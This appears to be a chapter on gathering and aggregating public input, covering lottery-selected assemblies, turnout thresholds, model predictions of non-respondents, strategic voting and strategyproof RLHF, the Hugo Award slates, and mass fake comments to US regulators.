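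### Lottery selection

Some questions take days to understand, and few people will study them for a survey fee. Governments increasingly put such questions to citizens' assemblies, whose members they choose by lot. The organiser invites thousands of randomly chosen people, asks those willing to serve for their age, education and other traits, and draws a panel from them with quotas for these traits. The members then hear experts, argue and make recommendations.

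Typically 2% to 5% of those invited volunteer, according to a 2020 paper by Bailey Flanigan and colleagues, *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, did slightly better, getting about 1,750 volunteers for 110 places after writing to 30,000 households. It cost about £520,000, or nearly £5,000 per member. Because people who are randomly invited still choose whether to volunteer, an assembly can have the participation bias of an open call. Quotas remove the part of that bias that comes from known traits. Climate Assembly UK also set a quota for how worried people were about climate change, based on a national poll, which is a sensible precaution when opinions on the subject are likely to affect who volunteers.

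Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for ten seats, and a panel that matches the population needs four graduates and six non-graduates. Each graduate has a 5% chance of a seat (4/80), and each non-graduate has a 30% chance (6/20). Some inequality is unavoidable, but older software made it much worse than necessary. It filled seats one at a time, choosing at random among volunteers whose selection seemed unlikely to make the quotas harder to meet later. This usually produced a panel that met the quotas, but it gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection.

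LEXIMIN, the selection method in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021), assigns a probability to each of a set of valid panels. A volunteer's chance of a seat is the total probability of the panels that include them. LEXIMIN makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. There are too many valid panels to list, so the program starts with a few and finds the fairest probabilities for those. It then adds the panel that would improve fairness most, and repeats this until no new panel helps. Finally, it draws one panel at random using those probabilities.

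In one assembly, 321 people volunteered for 30 seats, so an equal lottery would have given each a 9.3% chance. The older software gave the volunteer least likely to be chosen at most a 0.03% chance, while the algorithm LEXIMIN raises that minimum to 4.7%. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser, had used LEXIMIN to select more than 40 panels. The method is fair among volunteers, but it does not address the absence of the 95% or more who never volunteered.

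Unequal chances of selection give people a reason to lie about their traits. In the ten-seat example, a graduate who claims not to have a degree raises her chance from 5% to 29%. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports anecdotes from organisers that people do misreport their traits. They usually claim to belong to groups that are scarce among the volunteers, choose traits that are hard to check, and act alone. LEXIMIN protects against very low chances but not very high ones, so someone who claims a rare combination of traits may be almost certain of a seat. An alternative called Goldilocks limits both extremes.

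de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, make every valid panel equally likely. In principle, an organiser could do this by drawing people at random and starting again whenever the group broke a quota, but that would take far too long. Their program gets the same result quickly enough to handle 78 of the 86 real cases they tried. They prove that for large pools it resists misreporting about as well as any method can, although volunteers' chances are less equal than under LEXIMIN. Organisers can also take simpler precautions, such as setting quotas on traits they can verify and not announcing which groups are short of volunteers.

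In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied the idea to the people who rate AI responses. They used LEXIMIN to draw a panel of 145 from 1,394 raters, matched to US adults on seven traits, and trained a model only on the panel's ratings. Another AI model then used the principles from the 2023 Anthropic exercise to compare its answers with those of a model trained on everyone's ratings. It preferred the panel's model 62% of the time. The figure was only 52% for a model trained on all the raters, with each weighted by their chance of being drawn.

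The 52% is probably the better guide to what a representative set of raters adds. The paper proves that weighting gives each rater the same influence they would have on average over many panels, so the further ten points must come from something else, such as luck in drawing that one panel or training on a tenth as much data. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, so a panel can match a population on measured traits even when most of its members live elsewhere.

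Two proposals would give such panels authority over AI. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would select three model constitutions. A company would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast AI should develop.

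### Turnout thresholds and compulsory response

A turnout threshold is meant to stop a tiny minority from deciding for everyone, but it can also let a minority win by not voting. Suppose there are 100 eligible voters and at least 50 must vote for the result to count. Of those willing to vote, 35 support a proposal and 20 oppose it. If all 55 vote, the proposal passes. If the opponents stay home, turnout is only 35 and it fails. It still fails if 14 of the opponents vote, because turnout is then 49, but if 15 vote, turnout reaches 50 and the proposal passes.

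In June 2025, Italians voted on five proposals to repeal parts of existing laws. Four concerned employment, and the fifth would have cut the residence required for citizenship from ten years to five. The constitution makes such a vote valid only if a majority of eligible voters take part. Parties in the governing coalition encouraged people to abstain, and Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni went to her polling station but did not take any ballot papers. Nearly nine in ten voters supported the employment proposals and about 65% supported the one on citizenship, but all five failed because turnout was about 30%.

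The 70% who did not vote included opponents who followed that advice and people who did not care or had not heard of the vote, and the result does not show how many were in each group. Tactical abstention also weakens the secret ballot, because if most opponents stay home, anyone who sees a neighbour at the polling station can guess how she voted.

A better rule requires a minimum number of votes for the winning side. In the example, the proposal might need a majority and at least 25 votes in favour. It would pass with 35 whether or not the opponents voted, so they would gain nothing by staying home. Under Denmark's constitution, for example, voters can reject a bill that parliament has passed only if a majority of those voting, and at least 30% of the whole electorate, vote against it.

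Any turnout threshold favours whatever happens when too few people vote. In Italy that was existing law, while under Facebook's 30% threshold it was the company's own proposal. An operator that wants a threshold should therefore keep the current rules when turnout falls short, so that low turnout doesn't let it impose its own changes.

Making people answer is a more direct way to raise turnout. Turnout in Australian federal elections rose from under 60% in 1922 to over 91% in 1925, after parliament made voting compulsory. The fine for not voting is now A$20. When Canada made its long census questionnaire voluntary in 2011, the response rate fell from about 94% to 69%, and Statistics Canada withheld results for more than a thousand small communities because the data were too poor. The government made the form compulsory again for 2016, and the response rate rose to about 97%. By Meng's formula,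 the fall from 94% to 69% would more than double the error even if *ρ* stayed the same.

Most operators cannot fine people for not answering, but an app can block its users until they answer, which adds many careless clicks to the count. For example, 30% of users might have no opinion of an update and click "like" or "dislike" at random. If 80% of the other users like the update, measured approval is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%, or 71%. A "no opinion" button helps, but people in a hurry may still press whichever button is nearest. Requiring an answer makes most sense when questions are important and rare, as in a national election or a census.

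### Predicting the missing answers

An operator can also use a model to predict what people who did not respond would have said. This can work fairly well with enough information about each person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and asked it to answer survey questions as each person would. Its answers matched theirs about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers about 81% of the time, so the model was 85% as accurate as they were. Given only demographic details, it was 71% as accurate as they were.

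Later results were weaker. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 studies with models given each participant's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. The average correlation between predicted and real answers was only about 0.2, and the predictions varied less than the real answers.

Predictions are usually more accurate for groups than for individuals because some of the errors cancel out. Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the criteria in their dataset could predict how 982 people, some of whom had not helped write the criteria, would rank new chatbot responses. The criteria correctly predicted an individual's preferred response slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They matched the group's average ranking on about 75% of comparisons.

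Errors do not cancel if they all point the same way, which is likely when the model was trained only on people who chose to answer. People who ignored a comment period have not given two-hour interviews either, so the operator may know little about them except age, address and type of boat. Prediction then has the same flaw as reweighting. A model trained on only the 500 comments would produce what look like answers from 10,000 people, but it would estimate that 60% of silent leisure owners opposed the closure, when the real figure is 34%.

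Predictions are more promising when the model has a random sample to learn from. In *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* (2024), Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo studied Brazilians' preferences among policies from the 2022 presidential campaign. They found that a random sample combined with a model's predictions reflected all participants' preferences more accurately than the sample alone. This could let an operator survey fewer people, as long as it still surveys some of them properly.

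Even a perfectly accurate prediction that someone would agree is not the same as their consent. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a fisherman would sell his mooring for £5,000. If a harbour authority takes the mooring and leaves £5,000 on his doorstep, it has not bought the mooring from him. Agreeing is an act that changes what the authority is entitled to do. If the authority had asked, he could have refused, bargained, or pointed out that two other boats depend on the same mooring. A vote also authorises a decision, as well as giving information about what people want.

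Rough predictions of silent people's views are useful as estimates, published separately from the real answers, to warn an operator that its participants may be unusual. The fact that silent people currently have no influence does not justify counting those predictions as votes. The case is different if people choose to let a model vote for them and can see and change each vote before the model casts it, because they have then consented, much as a shareholder does by appointing a proxy. But people who ignore an invitation to vote will often ignore an invitation to appoint a model too.

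## Choosing how to count answers when people answer strategically

Even when the right people answer, some of them may have good reason not to answer truthfully. Take 100 members of a club who choose among three options with a Borda count, giving two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. Their true preferences are:

- 48 prefer A to B and B to C.
- 47 prefer B to A and A to C.
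- 5 prefer C to A and A to B.

If everyone votes honestly, A gets 148 points, B gets 142 and C gets 10. B's supporters can help B by moving A from second place to last, a tactic called burying. Each ballot changed this way takes a point from A and gives it to C, which seems harmless because C is so far behind. If six supporters do this, A and B tie at 142, and if a seventh joins them, B wins by 142 to 141.

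A's supporters can bury B in the same way. If everyone in both camps does it, A gets 101 points, B gets 94 and C wins with 105, although 95 of the 100 members think C is the worst option. C wins only if nearly everybody lies. Even with all 47 of B's supporters burying A, at least 45 of A's 48 supporters have to bury B. But if everyone in both camps does so, the ballots are useless as a record of what people want, since 95 of them rank C second.

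### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that changing the counting rule cannot fully solve this problem. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit. The theorem covers every rule that meets three conditions:

- Voters may rank the options in any order.
- The rule picks one winner from the rankings without using chance.
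- At least three options can win.

Any strategyproof rule of this kind is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter always gets her favourite among the options that can win.

Ann and Bob are choosing between Thai food, pizza and curry. Bob's ballot rules out the option he ranks last, and Ann's ballot then decides between the other two. Ann likes Thai best, then pizza, then curry, while Bob likes pizza best, then Thai, then curry. If Bob honestly ranks curry last, they eat Thai. If he ranks Thai last, they eat pizza, so he does better by lying.

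The other voters' ballots determine each voter's menu, which is the set of outcomes she can bring about with her own ballot. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use an older result that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it always gives each voter her favourite outcome from her menu. When people share power, Bob's ballot changes Ann's menu, and the best way for him to change it depends on what she will pick. With only two options, this problem disappears because voting for the one you prefer can never hurt you. With three or more, the only way to remove it in every case is to let one person choose among all the options.

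Replacing rankings with scores or ticks does not remove the incentive to vote strategically, because Gibbard's version of the theorem covers any form of ballot. If at least three results are possible and nobody is a dictator, some voter's best ballot always depends on what others do.

The theorem guarantees only that somebody could gain by lying in at least one situation. Such situations may be rare, voters may not recognise them, and the lie may do little harm. In the club's election, no single member can change the honest result by lying. Seven members would have to lie, either because someone organised them or because they all had the same idea.

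### Median and random rules

Each of the theorem's conditions suggests a way to avoid its conclusion. One is to ask questions on which people's preferences have a simple shape. For example, five people might be deciding how long a chatbot's answers should be, with ideal lengths of 50, 100, 150, 300 and 900 words. If the operator uses the average, honest answers give 300 words, but the person who wants 900 can get exactly that by answering 3,900.

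The median, or middle answer, is 150 words. Her answer is already above it, so giving a bigger number changes nothing, and giving a number below 150 would pull the result further from what she wants. The same reasoning applies to everyone else, but it requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one ideal point and likes results less the further they move from it in either direction. In 1980 Hervé Moulin worked out which rules are strategyproof for such preferences, and the median is the simplest useful one.

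Many questions put to people are about amounts, such as a time limit, a budget or a fee. Facebook's June 2012 ballot asked users to accept or reject a package that lifted a 180-day limit on storing certain data. If Facebook had asked separately how many days the limit should be and used the median answer, users would have had little to gain from answering strategically.

The median has drawbacks too. It ignores how much people care, so two people who badly need long answers count no more than two who slightly prefer short ones. Some preferences are also not single-peaked. A user might think half an explanation of a drug's risks is worse than either a full explanation or a plain refusal. When a decision has several parts, taking the median of each can produce a combination that nobody wants. If three people each want to fund a different one of three projects, the median for every project is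 no funding.

The operator can also draw one ballot at random and follow it, a method called random dictatorship. A voter's ballot then matters only if the operator draws it, so she has every reason to put her true first choice on it. In the club's election, this method gives A a 48% chance, B 47% and C 5%. A 5% risk of the result that 95% of people dislike most may be acceptable for choosing a weekly film, since every group gets its share of picks over a year, but it would be a poor way to choose a constitution.

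### Raters as voters

Standard RLHF in effect uses a Borda count to combine raters' choices between chatbot answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) pointed out in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this can give raters a reason to lie.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of the Borda result. Fitting the reward model adjusts each answer's score until its predicted win rate, averaged over all the answers it might face, equals its actual win rate among raters. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so the answers that won most often get the highest scores. An average win rate is a Borda total on a different scale. If the club's 100 members were raters and A, B and C were chatbot answers, A would win 74% of its comparisons, B 71% and C 5%. If seven of B's supporters chose C whenever they saw it next to A, A's win rate would fall to 70.5%, and the reward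 model would put B first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues took this incentive from voting theory and did not check whether raters act on it. A contractor who earns a few cents per comparison probably cares more about finishing quickly than about which answer wins. The danger is greater when raters have a stake in the result, as campaigners do on a political question. Raters may also misreport to increase their own influence or pay. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers this problem among workers for services such as navigation apps.

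Raters may also lie because a comparison doesn't let them show how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US scheme for low-income students. The minority who need the grant care a great deal, but each of their comparisons counts the same as anyone else's, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. No method that uses only comparisons can reliably find the option with the greatest average benefit. A low-income student who understood the system might therefore, understandably, rank every rival answer lower than she honestly would.

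Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. In a test on data from raters who were told to reward either helpfulness or harmlessness, the ranges were wider, relative to the differences between answers, than when all raters had the same instruction. Wider ranges can warn a developer that raters disagree, but they look much the same whether raters are lying or honestly disagreeing.

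A Borda count also gives power to whoever supplies the options. Halpern and colleagues warn that adding near-copies of an answer can change the scores of the others. In the club's election, someone could add B2, a slightly worse version of B that everyone ranks just below it. With four options, a first choice earns three points. A gets 201 points and B gets 242, so B wins even though nobody has lied. Chatbots easily produce many versions of the same answer, so developers should merge near-copies before counting votes. The same applies to public exercises in which participants can submit their own statements.

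### What strategyproof training costs

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied raters who lie to influence the finished model. In their setup, each of *k* raters compares *n* pairs of answers, and each answer has *d* measurable features, such as brevity or warmth. Each rater gives every feature a weight, and the weighted sum of an answer's features is how much she likes it. An honest rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with her true weights, while a strategic rater chooses as if she had different weights. The developer estimates each rater's weights from her choices and looks for the behaviour that raters like most on average.

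Raters can easily exaggerate their preferences in this model. Someone with a mild preference sometimes picks the other answer, so a rater can appear to care strongly by always choosing the same side.

A small example shows how a rater can benefit from lying. One rater cares only about brevity and another only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Answer *a* scores 0.5 on both features, while answer *b* scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, *a* wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, her reported score for *a* drops to 0 and *b* wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The winning answer's true value to her rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while its value to the other rater falls from 0.5 to 0.

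One liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten raters care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 1, and an eleventh cares only about politeness. Answer *a* is accurate. Answer *b* is inaccurate but very slightly more polite, and it is full of emoji, which none of the raters care about. Honest ratings would give *a* a total of about 10 and *b* a total of 0.01. But the eleventh rater answers as if she cared only about emoji, with a weight of 10. Her rating for *b* can then just exceed the other ten raters' combined rating for *a*, so the developer picks *b*. She gains 0.01, and the others lose nearly all the value they would have got from *a*.

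Both examples defeat a published method that adds up raters' estimated preferences. A developer could stop the second attack by scaling every rater's weights to the same size, but a person with a mild preference would then count as much as one with a strong preference.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any fully strategyproof method can perform *k* times worse than the best possible one. The proof turns an election into a training problem in which each option is a possible answer, and each rater values her favourite at 1, her second choice at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it must either let one rater decide or choose between only two answers.

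Letting one rater dictate the result can turn out badly, and so can considering only two answers. With ten raters, the dictator's favourite might be everyone else's last choice, while her second choice is the favourite of the other nine. Obeying her produces a total benefit of about 1, when nearly 10 was available. If the method considers only two answers, both might be almost worthless to everybody. Drawing a dictator at random doesn't improve the guarantee. Ten raters might each have a different favourite but share a second choice. Each favourite is worth about 1 in total and the shared second choice nearly 10, but the random dictator never picks it.

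This is a worst case, and Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by making stronger assumptions. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins. Their key assumption is that the developer can turn each feature up or down without affecting the others. The best model then has as much as possible of each feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of each with a negative one. Raters in effect vote yes or no on each feature separately, and nobody gains by lying in a vote between two options.

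If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof. With limited data, the most a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(*d*/*n*), provided her comparisons cover all the ways the model might behave. The bound on the loss in quality has two parts, one proportional to √(*d*/*k*) and the other to *k*√(*d*/*n*).

These conditions are hard to meet because the features of real answers are linked. For example, a chatbot can't make an answer both as short and as complete as possible. The method also needs a lot of data. With 100 raters and ten features, *k*√(*d*/*n*) falls below 1 only when each rater has made more than 100,000 comparisons. In OpenAI's 2025 survey, each participant ranked four responses to each of at most 20 prompts, giving at most 120 comparisons. The bound may be far too pessimistic, but it guarantees nothing with that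 little data.

The median rater must also resemble the average one, but doesn't when a minority cares intensely. Most users of the college chatbot would give the Pell Grant a slightly negative weight, so the median would be negative no matter how many raters the developer hired.

Wojtowicz and colleagues use chance instead. They show that a single model can match the average effect of a random dictatorship, because a chatbot's answers already vary at random. If 70% of raters prefer one of two answers, the model gives that answer roughly 70% of the time. In the worst case, this too can lose almost all the available benefit, when a few people care strongly about something that most people mildly oppose. That pattern did not arise when the researchers tested the method on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and self-driving car dilemmas, so the loss was limited.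 Even so, some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data would have been better off with a model that chose between answers by tossing a coin. The same was true under standard RLHF, and even when the researchers maximised total benefit.

They also found that standard RLHF can be strategyproof. This holds if raters always choose the answer they prefer, the model gets the same mix of questions in use as in training, and it picks answers with the probabilities it has learned. Such a model in effect answers each question by copying a random rater, so raters who misreport their preferences can only hurt themselves. But developers usually go further and train the chatbot towards the highest-scoring answers. The more they do this, the more it matters which answer comes first, and raters again have a reason to rank rivals to their favourite lower than they really would.

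Some researchers propose paying raters to be honest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment rules that reward honesty even when nobody can check an answer. Under one of them, Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum from 2004, people give their own answer and guess how others will answer, and they are paid more for answers that turn out to be more common than people guessed. This suits contractors who only want the fee, but it will not sway a campaigner who values the result more than the payment.

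Developers can also train a counting rule to resist lies, by searching for false answers that would benefit the person giving them and penalising the rule for each one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews this approach, mostly for auctions. The approach's main weakness is that a poor search misses the most effective lies, so a rule can look safe in training and then fail when a participant finds a lie the search missed.

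### The Hugo Award slates

Strategic voting is hard to document because ballots seldom show why people voted as they did. The Hugo Awards for science fiction are an exception because the organisers of a voting bloc published their instructions. Members of the annual World Science Fiction Convention, or Worldcon, choose the winners in two stages. In 2015 each member could nominate up to five works in each category, and the five works with the most nominations became finalists. Members then ranked the finalists in a second vote.

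The author Larry Correia had encouraged his readers to register and vote since 2013, in a campaign that became known as the Sad Puppies. In 2015 its new organiser, Brad Torgersen, published a slate, or list of recommended nominees. Theodore Beale, an editor who writes as Vox Day, published an overlapping list called the Rabid Puppies. Their supporters were real people with valid memberships, so identity checks would not have stopped them. (One person posing as many is a different problem.)

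The 2015 Hugo Awards received 2,122 valid nominating ballots (Hugo Awards, *2015 Hugo Awards*). *A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs* (Quinn and Schneier, 2016) reports that slate works took all five of the original places in 7 of 17 categories. In six more, every eligible slate work got a place, and other works got places only because the slates listed too few to fill all five.

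The slates succeeded because other voters split their nominations among many works. Of the 1,044 people who nominated in the novelette category, about 29%, or roughly 300, mostly chose slate works. Only 24% of the rest, about 180 people, named any of the five most popular works outside the slates. Quinn and Schneier add that a slate makes voting easier for people who haven't read the works, since they can support it out of agreement with its organisers' politics. A nomination is supposed to mean that the voter thinks a work deserves an award. Some slate voters no doubt admired the works, but the totals could no longer be read that way.

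In the second vote, members rejected the slates in large numbers. They cast 5,950 ballots, which The Christian Science Monitor's *Hugo Awards* reports was 65% more than the previous record. The Hugo Awards' *2015 Hugo Award Winners Announced* (2015) records that they chose "No Award" in five categories, as many times as in the prize's entire earlier history. The only slate work to win was the film *Guardians of the Galaxy*, which would almost certainly have been a finalist without the slates.

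In the novel category, the books that finished first and second were on the ballot only because two authors on the slates had given up their places. *The Three-Body Problem* beat *The Goblin Emperor* in the last round by 2,649 votes to 2,449, according to Sasquan's *2015 Hugo Award Statistics* (2015).

Quinn and Schneier helped design a new nomination rule called E Pluribus Hugo. Members still name up to five works, but each ballot is worth one point, split equally among its works that are still in the running. Each round eliminates one of the two works with the fewest points, whichever appears on fewer ballots. Each ballot's point is then split equally among its remaining works, and the rounds continue until only the finalists are left.

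If 200 people nominate the same slate of five works, each work starts with 40 points. Late in the count, two slate works might remain with 100 points each, alongside four other works with 120 each. The two slate works have the fewest points, so one of them is eliminated, and the slate ends with one finalist out of five. Under the old rule, if no other work had more than 160 nominations, all five slate works would have become finalists.

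Using points alone would have weakened slates further, but it would also have rewarded members for naming a single favourite, because that work would get the whole point. Members who name only one work scatter their support even more, which helps a slate. Comparing how many ballots name each work in each elimination reduces the incentive to do this.

To measure the effect, Quinn and Schneier added imaginary voters, all supporting the same five works, to the real ballots from 2014. They also tested a stricter version in which a ballot with two surviving works gives each a third of a point, and a ballot with three gives each a fifth. The table shows what share of all voters had to support the slate for it to be sure of its places.

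| Finalists from the slate | Old rule | New rule | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 10.5% | 26% | 35% |
| 4 of 5 | 12.5% | 36.5% | 49% |
| 5 of 5 | 19% | 54% | 66% |

The improvement on the actual 2015 ballots was smaller. The slates would have lost one finalist in six categories and two finalists in two others, leaving every category with at least one finalist from outside the slates. Schneier (2016), in *Analyzing EPH*, concluded that a slate loses about one finalist per category under the new rule, and that the rule cannot stop slate voting unless more other members vote. The rule seems to do little harm. *Approval-Based Shortlisting* (2020) found that in the years it examined, the eventual winners were always among the seven works with the most nominations.

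The new rule took effect in 2017, along with an increase from five finalists to six. Beale adapted at once, backing only one or two works in most categories instead of trying to fill them, according to File 770's *rabid puppies 2017 arrives* (2017). File 770's *Measuring the Rabid Puppies Effect on the 2017 Hugo Ballot* (2017) estimates that he had 80 to 90 supporters. Of his 22 entries, 16 received enough votes to become finalists, but officials disqualified five of those, leaving 11.

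A small group could still get a work onto the ballot, but it no longer controlled the list. Some of the change may have happened because the campaign had fewer supporters. A proportional rule like this one suits a channel that produces a list, such as finalists or topics for discussion, but it doesn't help when the operator must choose a single policy.

### Limiting what voters know

Many tactics depend on knowing how others will vote. Seven of B's supporters can win the Borda election for B, but only if they know that A leads by about six points and C is far behind. An operator can make these tactics harder by not publishing running totals. Quinn and Schneier argue that under E Pluribus Hugo, a bloc whose choices don't overlap with other voters' can gain at most one extra finalist by dividing its votes cleverly. The bloc would need to predict both the points and the number of ballots of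 its weakest rival, which they consider very unlikely.

Secrecy does not stop simpler tactics. The 2015 slates worked because their supporters voted alike, which did not require predicting anyone else's ballot. Secrecy can even favour organised groups, which can poll their own members while everyone else has to guess. It also prevents some useful tactics, such as abandoning a candidate with no chance of winning in order to stop a worse one.

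A sensible compromise is to hide the totals until voting closes and then publish the ballots without names. The Hugo administrators gave Quinn and Schneier access to the anonymised ballots they needed to test the new rule on real votes. Publishing ballots also helps people plan strategic votes for the next election, so it is safer for a single decision than for an annual one.

### When tactical voting is acceptable

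Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees argue in *In Praise of Manipulation* (2008) that democrats should not worry much about tactical voting. They respond to two common objections, that it is insincere and that it makes decisions less transparent.

On the first point, they separate sincere tactics from insincere ones. In an election where each person votes for one option, 48 people might support B, 47 A and 5 C. If C's supporters prefer A to B, they can vote for A, which then wins by 52 to 48. They have not voted for their favourite, but they do want A to beat B. The result is better by most standards, because 52 of the 100 voters prefer A to B, and B would have won if everyone had voted for their favourite. In contrast, someone who buries A in a Borda count ranks C above A without wanting C to beat A. So the problem is partly counting rules that reward people for claiming to like things they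 dislike.

Dowding and van Hees accept that tactical voting can make a decision harder to follow, but they think it is often a virtue in a democracy. To use a vote well, people have to find out what others want and which compromises could win, and they may learn from doing so.

This is a good defence of tactics in making decisions if everyone has a similar chance to use them, but often they don't. A trade association can pay somebody to work out the best way to vote, while a person who fills in the form honestly loses influence without knowing it. An operator can reduce this advantage by choosing a rule whose tactics are easy to understand and explaining those tactics to everyone.

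The defence of tactical voting is much weaker when the operator wants to find out what people think. If a parks department asks residents which of three playgrounds is in the worst condition, tactical answers may send the repair crew to the wrong one. Hired raters have even less claim to vote tactically, since their job is to judge answers on behalf of users who have no say. But a member of the public who helps to write a chatbot's rules is taking part in a decision that will affect her, so she may reasonably back a compromise she can live with.

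## Keeping out false and duplicated input

The Hugo organisers had no grounds for throwing out the slate voters' ballots, because each came from a different paying member. They could have rejected ballots if one person had cast fifty or signed other members' names.

Reports of "fake comments" often run together four practices that call for different responses.

| Practice | What the operator gets wrong | How to detect it |
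|---|---|---|
| Inventing people | Whether the participant exists | Compare names with a register |
| Using real people's names without consent | Whether those people hold the view | Ask them |
| One person answering many times | How many people answered | Look for links between accounts |
| Real people sending text that a campaign wrote | Nothing, if they agree with it | No need |

Inventing people, borrowing their names and opening extra accounts are all forms of Sybil attack, also called a false-identity attack. Sending a letter that somebody else wrote, however, is ordinary politics, as the law professor Nina Mendelson argues in a statement published with *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that recommends better procedures to other agencies. She notes that companies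 hire lawyers to draft their comments, and everyone still treats the views as the companies' own. A nurse who signs her union's letter deserves the same treatment. If ten thousand nurses sign it, the letter still makes only one argument, but it expresses the views of ten thousand people.

### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. These rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies for faster delivery (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, 2021). The FCC received 22 million comments. Four years later New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that 18 million were fake (Axios, *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments*, 2021).

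The comments called "fake" came from two different practices. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that about 7.7 million apparently came from one college student in California, who supported the rules and used invented names. About 8.5 million more came from a campaign that the largest broadband companies paid for. Its contractors hired lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details for marketing, to find people who agreed with the message. But the lead generators submitted millions of comments in the names of people who had never agreed to it.

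James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*, and did not find that they had broken New York law, Law&Crime reports. Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million. Richard Pierce, another law professor who wrote a statement for ACUS, says the companies paid consulting firms $8.2 million to generate comments, or about a dollar per comment. A sponsor that buys comments in bulk through a chain of contractors may never learn how the contractors got them, so an operator cannot rely on the sponsor's good faith.

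The two sides' fake comments roughly cancelled out in the count, but they still caused problems. Randolph May, a lawyer who had commented in every net neutrality proceeding for fifteen years, told ACUS that the flood of comments often overwhelmed the FCC's filing system and made it almost impossible to search for comments with useful data.

With the fakes removed, the comments correctly showed that most of the public opposed the repeal, but they overstated the size of that majority. In 2018 Ryan Singel of Stanford University picked out about 800,000 comments that were neither form letters nor obvious machine output, and 99.7% of them opposed the repeal. In a University of Maryland survey around the time of the decision, 83% of registered voters opposed it.

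### The emails against California's air rules

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against two rules meant to encourage a switch from gas to electric heating. The rules would have charged manufacturers fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters, and the agency's staff estimated that they would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments, but these rules attracted more than 20,000 opposing emails, all sent through CiviClick, a company that sells software for advocacy campaigns.

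The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* revealed CiviClick's role and reported that some of the supposed senders knew nothing about their emails. The agency had grown suspicious, and its staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Five replied, of whom two said they had sent the email and three said they had no knowledge of it.

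Los Angeles Times' *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), an opinion article, says that a majority of those who responded had not submitted the comments. That majority was three people out of five. Even if the five were a random sample of the senders, the share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and they were not a random sample, because people chose whether to reply. The share among all 172 emails could be anywhere from under 2%, if all 167 people who did not reply had sent theirs, to nearly 99%, if none of them had. Somebody who is startled to learn of an email in her name may be more likely to reply than somebody who remembers sending it, which would make the problem look worse than it was. But an invented person cannot reply, which would make it look better. The agency was right to say that it could not draw a definite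 conclusion.

CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, suggested that the three people had forgotten after nearly a year. He also denied that AI wrote the letters, though his company offers AI tools and has advertised itself as AI-powered. He said confidentiality agreements prevented him from explaining how the company generated the comments or found the people who sent them. The number of emails is not suspicious in itself, because Clevinger had earlier said that CiviClick contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates, and 20,000 emails would mean that about 4% responded.

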